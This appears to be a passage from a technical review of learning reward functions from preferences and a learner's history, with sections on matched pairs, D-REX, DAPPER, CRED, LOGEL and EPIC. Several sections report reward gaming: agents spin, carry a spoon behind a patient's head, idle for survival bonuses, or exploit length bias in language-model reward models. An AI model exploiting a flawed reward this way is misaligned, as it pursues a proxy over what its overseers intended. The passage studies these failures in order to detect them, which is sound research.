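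Judges should be able to call a pair equal, and the experimenter should keep those answers. Ties between runs of different skill are evidence about whether skill has value in itself. Some simulated judges already call pairs equal. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) uses a rule from an existing benchmark that labels a pair 0.5, meaning no preference, when the two returns are within a set margin. A separate rule discards pairs in which both returns are low. In a learner's history, that rule could remove the early pairs that remain after the search, such as Beam Rider's A and B.

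The choice of label also determines whose goal the reward function represents. Preferences reflect the judge's goal, and scores reflect their designer's. Either works for training a new agent to do a job, but neither shows what an unfamiliar learner was aiming at unless the judge or designer shares the learner's goal. Timestamps do reflect the learner's own goal, on the assumption that practice brought the learner closer to that goal, but they are the noisiest of the three labels on matched pairs.

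### What a learner's actions can reveal

An observer can also ignore the ranking and study the learner's choices. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) analyzes what this can achieve in principle. In its model, a learner acts through one long episode and receives a reward after each action. The observer sees the states and actions but never the rewards, and must estimate what is being rewarded. How well the observer can do this depends on how the learner learns.

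They first consider a "no-regret" learner. Regret is the total reward the learner has missed compared with the best it could have done, and a no-regret learner's average regret per step shrinks towards zero. An observer can always find a good action for such a learner's goal by guessing that the best action is whatever the learner did last time. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and there is only one state, following these guesses loses at most one more unit of reward than the learner lost. With many states, the observer copies the last action taken in each state, and the extra loss is at most one unit per state.

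No general guarantee extends beyond the best action. The proof uses a learner that picks the first action every time. This learner has no regret whether only that action is rewarded or all the actions are equally good. Its behaviour is identical in both cases, so any estimate of the rewards must be badly wrong in at least one, however long the observer watches.

Their second learner chooses by the Boltzmann rule, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β·R(a)). Here R(a) is the learner's current estimate of the action's reward, and β is a fixed number that controls how strongly it favours better actions. This is the Bradley–Terry formula applied to actions instead of clips. Since worse actions still occur, their frequencies show how much worse they are. If N(a) is the number of times the learner chose a, the observer's estimate of the difference between two actions is

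R(a) − R(b) = (1/β) · ln(N(a)/N(b)).

If β is 1 and the learner picks one action 730 times and the other 270 times, the estimated difference is about 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the observer's average error shrinks towards zero as the episode gets longer, if the learner's own estimates converge to the true rewards fast enough.

The proof also assumes that the observer knows β, since the same counts with β = 2 would give a difference of 0.5. The guarantee holds only once the learner has tried every action, and it weakens when some actions are very rare. The observer must also fix the sum of the rewards in advance, because adding a constant to all of them changes no choice. A similar guarantee that the observer can closely match the action probabilities implied by the true reward is still a conjecture.

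The two results describe different learners. In the example above, the Boltzmann learner picks the worse action 27% of the time and loses one unit of reward each time it does. It reveals its preferences because it keeps making these mistakes, but if it never stops, its average regret stays at 0.27 per step, so it isn't a no-regret learner.

With more than one state, the counts estimate action values, which are less useful than rewards for separating goals from skill. An action's value is its reward plus the most reward the learner can expect afterwards. In a game about coins, dodging a trap has a high action value because it keeps the remaining coins within reach, even though dodging earns nothing. To recover rewards from action values, the observer would need to know how actions change the state. The counts also compare only actions taken in the same state, and the theory fixes the overall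 level of action values in each state by assumption. So the counts don't show whether one state is better than another, which is what a T-REX reward function is supposed to estimate.

### Which part of the history is informative

The theory does not generally justify using timestamps to label closely matched pairs. A small total regret limits how much reward a learner misses but barely constrains when it misses it. For example, a learner allowed to lose 100 units over 10,000 steps could meet the bound by playing perfectly for 9,900 steps and then losing one unit at each of the last 100, so its latest behaviour would be its worst.

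It also suggests that the runs where a learner has settled down, which are easy to match, reveal little about its goal. Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) made this more precise for multi-armed bandits, where a learner repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown average payouts. In *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, they proved that if a learner tries a worse machine n times on average, no observer can guarantee an expected error below 1/(16·√n) in estimating its payout. Lowering this limit to 0.01 takes at least 39 tries. For two standard kinds of learner, they also give methods that come close to the limit, but the observer has to know which algorithm the learner uses.

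Exploration alone isn't enough. Guo and colleagues give the example of a learner that tries machines at random for a fixed period and then commits to the one that paid best. Its random choices don't depend on the payouts, so they reveal nothing about them, and the final choice reveals only which machine paid best.

*Learning from a Bandit Learner* (Petriconi, Menet and Vernade, 2026) presents a method for estimating what the learner believes about the payouts, which may differ from the truth. The method converts choice probabilities into estimated differences in payout, and the conversion becomes unstable once the learner nearly always picks the same machine. In the version that uses the normal distribution, raising a probability by 0.009 changes the estimated difference by about 0.03 units of the learner's uncertainty if the probability starts at 0.30, but by about 0.76 units if it starts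 at 0.001. The method therefore uses only the rounds in which the learner is still exploring.

More knowledge of the learner makes the problem easier. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) uses only states and actions, but assumes the observer knows how fast the learner updates its policy and that the updates are small. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, the observer sees each policy's parameters and a set of its trajectories. An experimenter who trained the learner may have all of this information, but someone with only video recordings has none of it.

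An observer who can intervene can learn even more. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, note that a fixed record of behaviour is often not enough to determine what agents want. Their observer adds payments to the agents' rewards and adjusts them to keep each agent's combined reward and payment as low as possible. If an agent values one action one unit more than another, the average payment for the less valued action settles one unit higher, which reveals the difference. This works for any no-regret learner, including those whose behaviour without payments reveals only their best action. Yorulmaz and Başar (2026), in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, extend the approach to games with several stages, where the observer sees only how each round actually played out.

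## Producing the pairs that the history lacks

If a learner's history contains too few matched pairs, an experimenter can often make new ones. The options depend mostly on what the experimenter has access to. A simulator that can save and reload its state allows nearly exact matches, while an experimenter with only recordings may have to give up on pairs and model how the learner improves.

### Branching from a shared state

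In a simulator with save states, an experimenter can load a game at step 500 and record one checkpoint playing the next 75 steps. Repeating this from the same state produces many recordings, or branches. All of them share a starting situation, an elapsed time and a policy, so these three factors cannot explain why a judge prefers one branch to another. The experimenter can also start from states late in the game, which time-aligned pairs from old recordings rarely reach.

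The branches differ only if something random happens, so the checkpoint should sample its actions instead of always taking the most likely one. This randomness produces different outcomes, but it also makes the agent play better in some branches than in others. Suppose a coin lies beyond a gap. In 100 branches, the agent falls into the gap 40 times and lands the jump 60 times, then turns towards the coin in 30 of those 60 and away from it in the other 30. Pairing every branch that has a coin with every branch that doesn't gives 30 × 70 = 2,100 pairs, but in 1,200 of them the agent fell in the branch without the coin. A reward for landing jumps explains those 1,200 as well as a reward for coins does, so the experimenter should keep only the 900 pairs in which both jumps landed.

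A stricter version replays one recorded sequence of actions in two copies of the level. One copy has a coin on the agent's path, and the other has it just beside the path. If the simulator is deterministic and collecting a coin changes nothing else, the agent moves identically in both, so survival, coverage and control are exactly equal. However, the actions no longer respond to the scene, so a judge who sees an agent walk past a coin may penalise the bad decision as well as the missing coin. The coin also disappears from one screen and stays on the other, so the network might learn to reward screens without coins. Varying the number of other coins in each copy would make that less likely.

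Branches need a score or a judge to label them, as do any runs from a single checkpoint. Only arguments support branching for this purpose, as nobody seems to have published a test of it.

### Adding noise to a trained policy

Someone who has a policy, or enough recordings to copy one, can make its play worse on purpose. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, used this to rank runs without a judge, a score or timestamps. Their method is D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation):

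1. Train a policy to copy the actions in a few unranked demonstrations.
2. Choose several noise levels. At a level of 0.25, the policy takes a random action a quarter of the time.
3. Record several runs at each level.
4. Rank runs with less noise above runs with more, and train T-REX on that ranking.

The Atari experiments used ten demonstrations and 20 runs at each of five noise levels. The best of three newly trained agents beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, all except Pong.

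The ranking is usually right because noise replaces good actions with bad ones. Let β be the probability that the copied policy picks the best action, and ε the noise level. If there are many actions to choose from, the probability of a worse action is about

1 − β(1 − ε).

With β = 0.8, that is 20% without noise, 60% at ε = 0.5 and 100% at ε = 1. Mistakes can also compound, because each may take the policy into situations the demonstrations never covered.

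Noise lowers both skill and goal outcome, so it doesn't produce matched pairs by itself. A courier whose handlebars jerk at random falls more often and delivers fewer parcels. Brown and colleagues reason that features more common in noise-free runs are probably good, and that features equally common at every noise level probably don't matter. By that reasoning, long survival and steady movement look like part of the goal, because noise disrupts them.

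They did check whether D-REX had learned only to reward survival, by training agents on a reward of +1 for every step.

| Game | Best demonstration | +1 per step | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 5,583.5 | 7,220.0 |
| Breakout | 59 | 68.9 | 94.7 |
| Enduro | 134 | 0 | 247.9 |
| Pong | 14 | −5.3 | −9.5 |
| Q\*bert | 850 | 17,073.8 | 22,543.8 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 1 | 801.0 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 624.0 | 1,122.5 |

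D-REX did better in every game except Pong, so its rewards contained more than a bonus for survival. But the extra part could still reflect another skill. In Seaquest, the screen with the lowest predicted reward showed the submarine one frame before a shark destroyed it. Brown and colleagues describe this as a shaped reward that helps the agent play well. It is misleading evidence about the goal, since being close to a shark doesn't reduce the score.

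The Bayesian REX experiments included no-op runs at the bottom of each Atari ranking. Without these runs, some agents sat at the start screen collecting a small reward for staying alive.

For matching, noise is more useful as a way to adjust skill. Suppose an early checkpoint lasts 300 steps and collects three coins on average, while a late one lasts 600 steps and collects twelve. The experimenter could add noise to the late checkpoint until it also lasts about 300 steps. If it then collects five coins, the two match on survival but differ in coins. However, the noise could also remove the advantage in coins. It would also make the late checkpoint move more jerkily, so the two would differ in control, and the network might learn to reward jerkiness.

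D-REX already produces some pairs that are more closely matched in competence. Runs at one noise level come from the same policy with the same amount of noise, so twenty of them make 190 such pairs, or 950 across five levels. D-REX treats these runs as equally good, although one may collect many more coins than another. A judge or a score could rank them, as with runs from a single checkpoint.

Tien and colleagues compared noise with checkpoints as a source of training runs for Reacher, the simulated arm that has to reach a target. They added noise at six levels to a fully trained policy and labelled the pairs with the true reward. Policies that learned from the noisy runs earned about as much true reward as those that learned from checkpoints, or more. The comparison covers only one task and measures the final policy's performance, not whether the learned reward credited skill. The reward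 that made the arm fold and spin was also learned from noisy runs, so the variety that noise adds didn't prevent that error.

### Training several learners

A learner's successive policies tend to behave alike, because each is a small change to the one before. *DAPPER* (Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues, 2025) calls this policy bias and avoids it by training new policies from scratch. In each round, the method trains a policy on the reward learned so far, asks a judge ten questions comparing the new policy's runs with those of earlier policies, and updates the reward. A discriminator network learns from past answers which pairs a judge can tell apart. It guides the choice of questions, and new policies earn extra reward for being easy to distinguish from old ones.

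The experiments used a simulation of ANYmal, a four-legged robot. In the main task, the robot had to walk with its body level and 45 cm above the ground. A simulated annotator preferred whichever run in a pair was closer to this posture and called the pair undecidable if both were about equally close. To set the threshold for undecidable pairs, Kadokawa and colleagues had five people compare videos of different postures. They couldn't decide on about 60% of pairs when the two runs were almost equally close to the target, but could always decide when the difference exceeded 0.4 on the study's scale.

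With the threshold at 0.4, DAPPER learned the posture, while methods that draw both runs from one policy failed within 2,000 questions. Even when the annotator could decide every pair, the standard single-policy method did worse than DAPPER, which supports the idea that policy bias is itself a problem. Training each policy took 12 to 13 minutes on one graphics card. The single-policy method still took about twice as long overall because it needed more rounds, even in its fastest reported setting. The team also ran policies learned in simulation on a real robot.

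DAPPER favours pairs that are easy to judge, which need not be equal in skill. A robot that walks and one that falls over would be very easy to compare, but the comparison wouldn't help separate skill from the goal. The experiment did hold some skills nearly equal, though. Training constrained every policy to walk forward at 1 m/s, give or take 0.2, with little sideways drift or turning and almost no collisions. Kadokawa and colleagues added these constraints to enforce basic requirements and make the questions easier. The constraints also acted much like a caliper, since the robots all walked at about the same speed and the annotator chose between postures. Kadokawa and colleagues didn't test whether this kept the learned reward from crediting skill.

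The method also makes little use of ties. It trains its reward network only on decided pairs and uses undecided pairs to train the discriminator. An undecided label can mean that two runs are equally good or that they are hard to rank, and only the first case is evidence that a difference in skill has no value.

Extra learners could help with matching if they acquire their abilities in different orders. One might learn to survive before it collects many coins, and another might do the reverse, so a run from one could match a run from the other even when no two runs from the same learner match. But timestamps would be less reliable across learners, because a fast learner may perform better in its second hour than a slow learner does in its third. The experimenter also needs a reward to train the new learners on. DAPPER uses the reward it has learned from the judge so far, but someone studying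 an unfamiliar agent would already have to know the agent's goal to train more learners with the same one.

### Planning for different possible goals

An experimenter with a list of possible goals can produce behaviour that pursues each of them. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) does this for robots. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as the length of a route and the distance it covers on grass or asphalt. The method draws many possible sets of weights from the current belief about them, keeps a varied selection, and plans the best trajectory for each. It then shows a person the pair of trajectories for which their answer should most reduce uncertainty about the weights.

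The same planner produces both trajectories, and each is as good as the planner can make it for its own assumed goal. Differences between them therefore reflect the goal more than ability. Their measured skill may still differ. For example, the planner may take a longer route when its goal includes avoiding asphalt than when its goal is only to arrive quickly.

CRED also changes the environment. If the shortest route is also the one with the least asphalt, no pair of sensible routes can show whether a person cares about distance or asphalt. The method searches for surfaces, object positions or wind strengths that make the possible goals lead to different behaviour. In a coin game, this would mean moving the coins away from the safest path.

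With simulated users in three tasks, the learned rewards reached correlations of 0.998, 0.979 and 0.906 with the true ones. A method that showed noisy variations on a single policy levelled off at around 0.6. Random trajectories in random environments did about as well as CRED in simulated navigation, but people found them hard to judge. In a study where 25 participants answered six questions per task, the median correlation for navigation was 0.78 with CRED and 0.57 with the random trajectories. Tung and colleagues had told the participants what to prefer, so that they could compare the learned rewards with a true one. They list computation as a limitation, because the method has to plan for many goals in every environment it considers.

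Choosing the most informative question doesn't usually produce matched pairs. Suppose a judge is equally likely to value runs at 1 point per coin or at 0.01 points per step survived. In a matched pair, both runs last 300 steps and one has four more coins. The chance that the judge prefers that run is 98% if coins matter and 50% if survival matters, so the answer provides 0.26 bits of information on average. If the run with four more coins is instead 400 steps shorter than the other, the chances are 98% and 2%, and the answer provides 0.87 bits on average.

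Pairs that set skill against the goal therefore distinguish between these two explanations much faster. They are less useful if the judge values both. Someone who cares mostly about coins and a little about survival would also prefer the shorter run, and that answer wouldn't reveal the smaller preference, though a goal-matched pair would.

### Telling the judge what to look at

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, start from demonstrations that taught some features of a task well and neglected others. For example, someone showing a robot arm how to carry coffee might keep it away from a laptop but pay little attention to its distance from people. Given a sorting of the features into well taught, neglected and irrelevant, the method keeps the weights learned for the first group, discards those for the second and pushes those for the third towards zero. Its uncertainty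 is greatest for the neglected features, so it tends to choose pairs of trajectories that differ in those. Each pair comes with an explanation that directs the person's attention to them.

In simulation, this starting belief recovered 13.0% more reward than the standard method after five questions and 11.3% more after ten. Merker and colleagues then tested it with 12 people. The new starting belief and the explanations each improved the learned reward, and they helped more together. Participants also found questions with explanations easier to answer. The study used a correct sorting of the features, so it doesn't show how much mistakes in the sorting would matter for real users.

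An explanation can partly replace matching, because a judge who follows the instruction ignores differences in everything else. It also has the same limitation as matching. In simulations with one neglected feature, the version with explanations did best after a few questions and then got worse. Merker and colleagues explain that answers about the neglected feature don't show how to balance it against the others. One participant was similarly unsure how much to prioritise the named feature.

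An experimenter could apply this to a coin game by putting survival in the irrelevant group and asking the judge to look only at coins. The weight on survival would then start near zero by assumption, and the judge's answers could never correct it.

### Putting existing runs in order

Sometimes a person is available to compare runs, but no new runs can be collected. In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) worked with a fixed set of runs from three snapshots of one learner, when it was nearly random, intermediate and expert. Their data are thus a small version of a learner's history, although they limited low-scoring runs to 10%.

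The Confusing Minigrid benchmark contains six gridworld tasks in which an irrelevant feature usually accompanies success. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves and settles when it stops. An expert walks to the goal and stops, so still water predicts success, but an agent can calm the water by stopping anywhere. In the other three, during training, the goal is usually in the same place or the key is usually yellow, and this changes at test time.

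The IMPEC (Information-Guided Preference Chain) method sorts runs into a chain from best to worst. It picks the run whose position should be most informative, then places it by asking a person to compare it with runs already in the chain. Runs that the person calls equally good share a place. Placing a run among 29 others takes about five comparisons if each one halves the remaining range, and the result implies up to 29 labels. IMPEC used part of its budget for this sorting and the rest for random pairs, while the baseline used only random pairs. The figures are average returns over five training runs, with standard deviations.

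| Task | Baseline | IMPEC | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 12.90 ± 8.20 | 18.13 ± 2.15 | 0.10 |
| Dynamic Obstacles | 7.17 ± 6.56 | 11.78 ± 2.82 | 0.09 |
| Lava | 8.70 ± 12.83 | 17.65 ± 1.97 | 0.08 |
| Lava-Position | 3.51 ± 1.26 | 7.21 ± 2.20 | 0.01 |
| Fetch | 10.60 ± 2.85 | 11.52 ± 1.17 | 0.26 |
| Go to Door | 1.58 ± 0.31 | 1.67 ± 0.53 | 0.37 |

IMPEC had a higher average than the baseline in every task, but only the Lava-Position result is significant at the 5% level. Chen and colleagues call the statistical evidence "not particularly strong". The baseline's large spread in Lava comes from training runs that failed because the reward network had learned the misleading goal. In a separate test with 25 training runs per method, 2 failed with IMPEC and 6 with the baseline (p = 0.082). A version that chose informative pairs but didn't sort them also failed 6 times, which suggests the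 sorting matters, though the numbers are small.

The ties that sorting produces are pairs matched on the goal, not on skill. They can show that still water has no value when two equally good runs differ in it, but only if the set contains such runs. In Dynamic Obstacles, random obstacles sometimes stop the agent away from the goal, which calms the water without any success. If every run with still water had reached the goal, no ordering could have separated still water from reaching the goal. The method may also be sensitive to wrong answers, since one mistake can misplace a run and produce many wrong labels.

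### Inferring the reward from the learner's updates

An observer who can't run the learner or question anyone can't make new pairs, but can still look for the reward that would explain each change in the learner's policy. Jacq and colleagues, who introduced this problem, assumed that the learner's policies constantly improve. Many algorithms and people sometimes get worse while learning, so *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* presents LOGEL, a method that depends less on this assumption.

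LOGEL assumes instead that the learner changes its policy in the direction that increases its expected return fastest:

new parameters = old parameters + α · G · w.

Here α is the step size and w is the list of reward weights. The matrix G records how much a small change in each policy parameter would change the expected total of each feature, such as coins or steps survived. The observer chooses the w that best predicts the changes the learner made.

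This can separate skill from the goal without any matched pairs. Suppose a policy has two parameters. Raising the first by one unit adds 2 coins and 100 steps to a run, while raising the second adds 100 steps and no coins. A learner that values only coins will raise only the first. Its later runs contain more coins and last longer, so a timestamp ranking can't show whether it valued coins or survival. Its updates show that it valued coins, because a learner that valued survival would have raised both parameters.

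This fails if every parameter affects coins and survival in the same proportion. If raising the second parameter added 1 coin and 50 steps, a reward of 1 per coin and a reward of 0.02 per step would produce the same updates. The confound then remains, just as it does when a history contains no overlap.

The simplest version of LOGEL requires the learner's parameters and step sizes. A more practical version estimates them from recordings of each successive policy, which adds error. According to the paper's error bound, more recordings per policy reduce the error, but watching more updates can't remove all of it. Both versions need a list of features whose weighted sum gives the reward.

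*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* replaces the weighted sum with a neural network. The method groups runs from neighbouring training episodes into bundles and fits one policy to imitate each bundle. Larger bundles contain more data but mix policies that differ more. The method still assumes that the learner follows the gradient with a small, known step size. The tests used simple motion-planning problems.

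These assumptions may fit poorly even when the experimenter trained the learner. PPO, which produced the T-REX demonstrations, limits how far a policy moves in one update, so plain gradient steps describe it only approximately. Even a perfect model of the updates would recover whatever reward the learner trained on, including any survival bonus added as a training aid.

### Cost, access and remaining confounds

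| Method | Access | Main cost | Held equal | Remaining confounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branching | Simulator with save states, a policy, a score or judge | Many short runs | Starting situation, time and policy | Luck in execution, value of the final position |
| Added noise | A policy, or recordings with actions | Extra runs | Little | Nearly every skill that noise disrupts |
| Several learners | Simulator, a reward to train on, a judge | Training each policy from scratch | Skills that the constraints cover | All other skills |
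| Planning for possible goals | Planner, list of features, a judge | Planning for many goals and environments | Planning ability | Skills missing from the list |
| Targeted queries | Demonstrations, list of features, a judge | The judge's time | Features the judge ignores, if the judge follows the instruction | Trade-offs between features |
| Ordering existing runs | Varied recordings, a judge | Hundreds of questions | Goal outcome, in tied runs | Skills that always accompany the goal |
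| Modelling updates | Recordings of successive policies, the update rule | Many runs per policy | Nothing | Skills that every update changes in proportion to the goal |

Only adding noise and modelling the learner's updates work without a score or judge. Adding noise leaves most of the original problem unsolved, and modelling the updates requires knowing how the learner learns.

An experimenter with both a simulator and a judge can combine several of the methods. Branching can supply pairs with equal skill and different outcomes, and moving the coins can supply pairs in which the less skilled run has the better outcome. The judge can also compare goal-matched pairs to test whether skill has value in itself.

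## Testing whether the learned reward follows the goal

The usual test of a learned reward function counts how often it picks the preferred trajectory in pairs it didn't train on. Those pairs normally come from the same source as the training pairs, so if skill and coins rise together in the training pairs, they also do in the test pairs, and a function that rewards skill instead of coins can pass.

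### Accurate rewards that produced failed policies

Tien and colleagues, whose Reacher arm spun instead of reaching for its target, showed that a learned reward can rank trajectories accurately and still produce the wrong behaviour. Besides Reacher, they used two simulations of robots that help a patient. In Feeding, the robot brings a spoonful of food to the patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, it scratches a spot on the patient's arm. For each task, they used the true reward to compare 324 noisy trajectories with one another, which produced 52,326 training pairs. Another 60 trajectories supplied 1,770 test pairs. They then trained some policies on the learned reward and others on the true reward, with three random seeds.

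| Task | Test accuracy | Success, trained on learned reward | Success, trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the failed policy had a higher average return under the learned reward than the successful policy did. In Reacher, the spinning arm averaged 45.0 and the arm that reached its target averaged 3.4. Poor training therefore doesn't explain the failures, because if the optimiser had merely failed to find good behaviour, the successful policy would have had the higher learned return.

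In the Reacher training data, states in which the arm turned quickly had slightly higher true rewards, so the network learned to give a small positive reward for speed. This did little harm on the test pairs, where the arm never turned very fast. But the new policy could raise the speed far beyond anything in the recordings, and the reward for speed grew with it. The network had also learned the wrong sign for one part of the distance to the target.

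The Feeding reward failed in a similar way. In most training trajectories, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so the network learned to reward moving it further in that direction. The robot then carried the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head.

Higher accuracy didn't guarantee a better policy either. When Tien and colleagues increased the Reacher data from 780 pairs to 52,326, test accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.6%, but the new policy's true return fell from −13.3 to −42.7. (Its success rate rose slightly, from 4% to 10%.)

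A reward for survival or smooth movement could cause the same problem, although spinning isn't competence in the sense used here and the experiment didn't use a learner's history. A small weight on skill barely lowers accuracy on ordinary test pairs, but an agent can still direct all its behaviour towards increasing that part of the reward.

### Splitting the test pairs by skill

Four tests can expose a reward for skill:

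1. Accuracy on held-out competence-matched pairs alone. A reward that credits only the matched skill scores about 50%.
2. Accuracy on pairs in which the less skilled trajectory did better on the goal. A reward for skill gets these wrong.
3. The size of the preference on goal-matched pairs. It should be close to zero if skill has no value in itself.
4. The behaviour of a new agent that trains on the learned reward by acting in the environment.

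Suppose an experimenter has 1,000 held-out pairs of runs from a coin game. In 900 pairs, the run with more coins also lasted longer. In 60, both runs lasted equally long, and in 40, the run with more coins was shorter. One learned reward counts only steps survived. The other follows coins but misranks about 7% of pairs.

| Pairs | Number | Survival reward correct | Coin reward correct |
|---|---|---|---|
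| Run with more coins lasted longer | 900 | 900 (100%) | 837 (93%) |
| Both runs lasted equally long | 60 | 30 (50%) | 56 (93%) |
| Run with more coins was shorter | 40 | 0 (0%) | 37 (93%) |
| All | 1,000 | 930 (93%) | 930 (93%) |

The two rewards have the same overall accuracy, although the survival reward can only rank matched pairs at random. Sixty independent pairs are enough to tell these two rewards apart, since random guessing would almost always score between 37% and 63%. A smaller flaw would take more pairs to detect.

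Language-model rewards show the same pattern, with answer length in place of survival. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) split their test pairs by whether the preferred answer was longer or shorter. A standard reward model built on Gemma2-9B was right on 66.4% of all pairs. Its accuracy was 80.9% when the preferred answer was longer and 47.6% when it was shorter.

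They then trained a small network to predict the reward from length alone, and penalised the reward model for agreeing with its predictions. The two accuracies moved to 69.1% and 66.4%. With a second base model, Qwen2.5-7B, the same penalty lowered overall accuracy slightly, from 70.1% to 69.8%, but raised the length-adjusted win rate from 68.3% to 72.6% when each reward model picked the best of eight answers. Choosing between the two Qwen reward models by overall accuracy would therefore have selected the one with the lower win rate.

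If exact matches are scarce, a regression can estimate what the reward would prefer at equal skill. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), a study of social bias in reward models, does this for length. For trajectories, the experimenter would call the run with more coins B and fit

log-odds that the reward prefers B = b₀ + b₁·(B's skill − A's skill).

The value b₀ is the preference at equal skill, and it is about zero for a reward based on skill alone. Where few pairs are nearly matched, the estimate relies on the straight-line formula. The skill difference must also vary across pairs. In one of the study's datasets, each pair differed only in a pronoun, which changed the length by a constant amount, so the regression couldn't separate the effect of the pronoun from the effect of length.

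### Testing goal-matched pairs

Neither run in a goal-matched pair should win, so the experimenter can measure the difference in predicted return instead of accuracy. Suppose two runs collect five coins each, but one lasts 100 steps longer and its predicted return is higher by 1. If an extra coin normally adds 2, then 100 steps of survival add as much predicted return as half a coin. The mean absolute difference matters as well as the mean, because the differences could average zero if the learned reward favours skill in some situations and penalises it in others. The test should include whole runs, because a constant reward per step cancels out in snippets of equal length.

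Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, ran a similar test on five reward models. For each school mathematics problem, they generated a correct answer (171 words on average), a wrong answer of about the same length (184 words), and a wordier version of the correct answer (477 words). If a model rewards correctness, it should score the correct answer above the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer is the original or the wordier version.

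The oldest of the five, based on DeBERTa, did no better than chance when the answers had similar lengths, but usually chose the correct answer when it was wordy. It is a real case of the fault in the coin example, where the reward tracked survival. Several newer models had the opposite fault and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the bias towards long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can introduce a bias towards short ones. A test for whether a learned reward favours survival should therefore also check whether it penalises survival.

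### What happened when researchers balanced length

Singhal and colleagues had earlier tried something close to matching. In three datasets, they discarded pairs until, for each difference in length, the longer answer won about as often as the shorter one, so length alone could no longer predict the label. The datasets were WebGPT (questions with human labels), Stack (technical questions with votes as labels) and RLCD (artificial dialogues).

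| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Correlation with length before | Correlation with length after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 61.5% | 52.6% | 0.72 | −0.13 |
| Stack | 70.0% | 61.9% | 0.55 | −0.09 |
| RLCD | 80.0% | 73.1% | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Balancing barely changed the bias in RLCD. It removed the bias in WebGPT, but the reward model was then little better than guessing. Some loss of accuracy is expected, because balancing discards data and because longer answers did win more often in the original pairs. The overall figures can't show how much of the loss came from no longer favoring longer answers.

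Results after training were also mixed. A language model trained on the balanced Stack reward wrote answers averaging 148 tokens (word fragments) instead of 257, and simulated judges preferred it to the standard version 57% of the time. For RLCD, the average answer length fell from 94 tokens to 82, and the judges preferred the new version 44% of the time.

Adding pairs worked better than discarding them, at least on the test data. Singhal and colleagues paired a rejected answer with a good answer to an unrelated question, and labelled the rejected answer as better. Correlations with length fell to between 0.35 and 0.43, and accuracy did not drop on any dataset. A good answer to the wrong question resembles skilled play that ignores the goal, so the equivalent for trajectories would be to rank a clumsy run that collects a few coins above a polished run that collects none.

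Other researchers keep the pairs and try to separate out the effect of length. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained a large reward model together with a small one designed to absorb the length bias, then discarded the small one, much like fitting a skill term and throwing it away. They report that the large model's rewards varied less with length. In a side experiment, *Patterning in Practice* (2026) gave less training weight to pairs in which the longer answer won and more to the others, which improved accuracy on the hard pairs of a standard test.

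A correction can also look successful only because errors cancel. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a method that estimates the effect of length on a finished reward model's scores and subtracts it. Across all answers to one set of questions, the average strength of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same question, the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter answers, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before. This is a reason to run trajectory tests separately for each level or starting state.

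### Comparing reward functions with EPIC

When the true reward is known, as in a benchmark, an experimenter can compare the learned reward with it directly. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced a measure for this called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison).

Two reward functions can differ and still make the same behaviour optimal. Doubling every reward doesn't change which policy is best. Neither does potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount factor and Φ is any bounded function of the state. For example, with little discounting, potential shaping can add a bonus for stepping towards a coin and an equal penalty for stepping away.

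EPIC first removes the shaping by replacing each reward R(s, a, s′) with

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where S and S′ are random states, A is a random action and E is the average over them. Shaping that raises the reward for entering a state lowers the average reward for leaving it, and the added terms make these effects cancel. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen collection of moves, and converts it to a distance:

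distance = √((1 − ρ)/2).

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits how much true return an agent can lose by optimising the learned reward. The guarantee requires the chosen moves to cover those that the best policies for both rewards would make. To show what happens without this coverage, they built a reward called Mirage for a maze. It matches the true reward except near a false goal on the far side of a wall, where it is higher than at the real goal.

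Measured on moves from a random policy, which seldom reached the false goal, Mirage was closer to the true reward than a reward learned by regression was, with a distance of 0.017 compared with 0.036. On a mixture of random and expert moves, Mirage was further away, at 0.397 compared with 0.026. Agents trained on Mirage had an average true return of −30.4, compared with −5.5 for agents trained on the regression reward.

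Tien and colleagues found such reversals without designing a reward to cause them. They measured how far the learned reward was from the true reward, both on the data used for reward learning and on the data from policy training.

| Learned reward | Distance on reward-learning data | Distance on policy-training data |
|---|---|---|
| Larger network | 0.210 | 0.707 |
| Smaller network | 0.233 | 0.598 |
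| Preferences with errors | 0.136 | 0.164 |
| Preferences without errors | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Some relevant inputs missing | 0.684 | 0.699 |
| All relevant inputs present | 0.165 | 0.309 |

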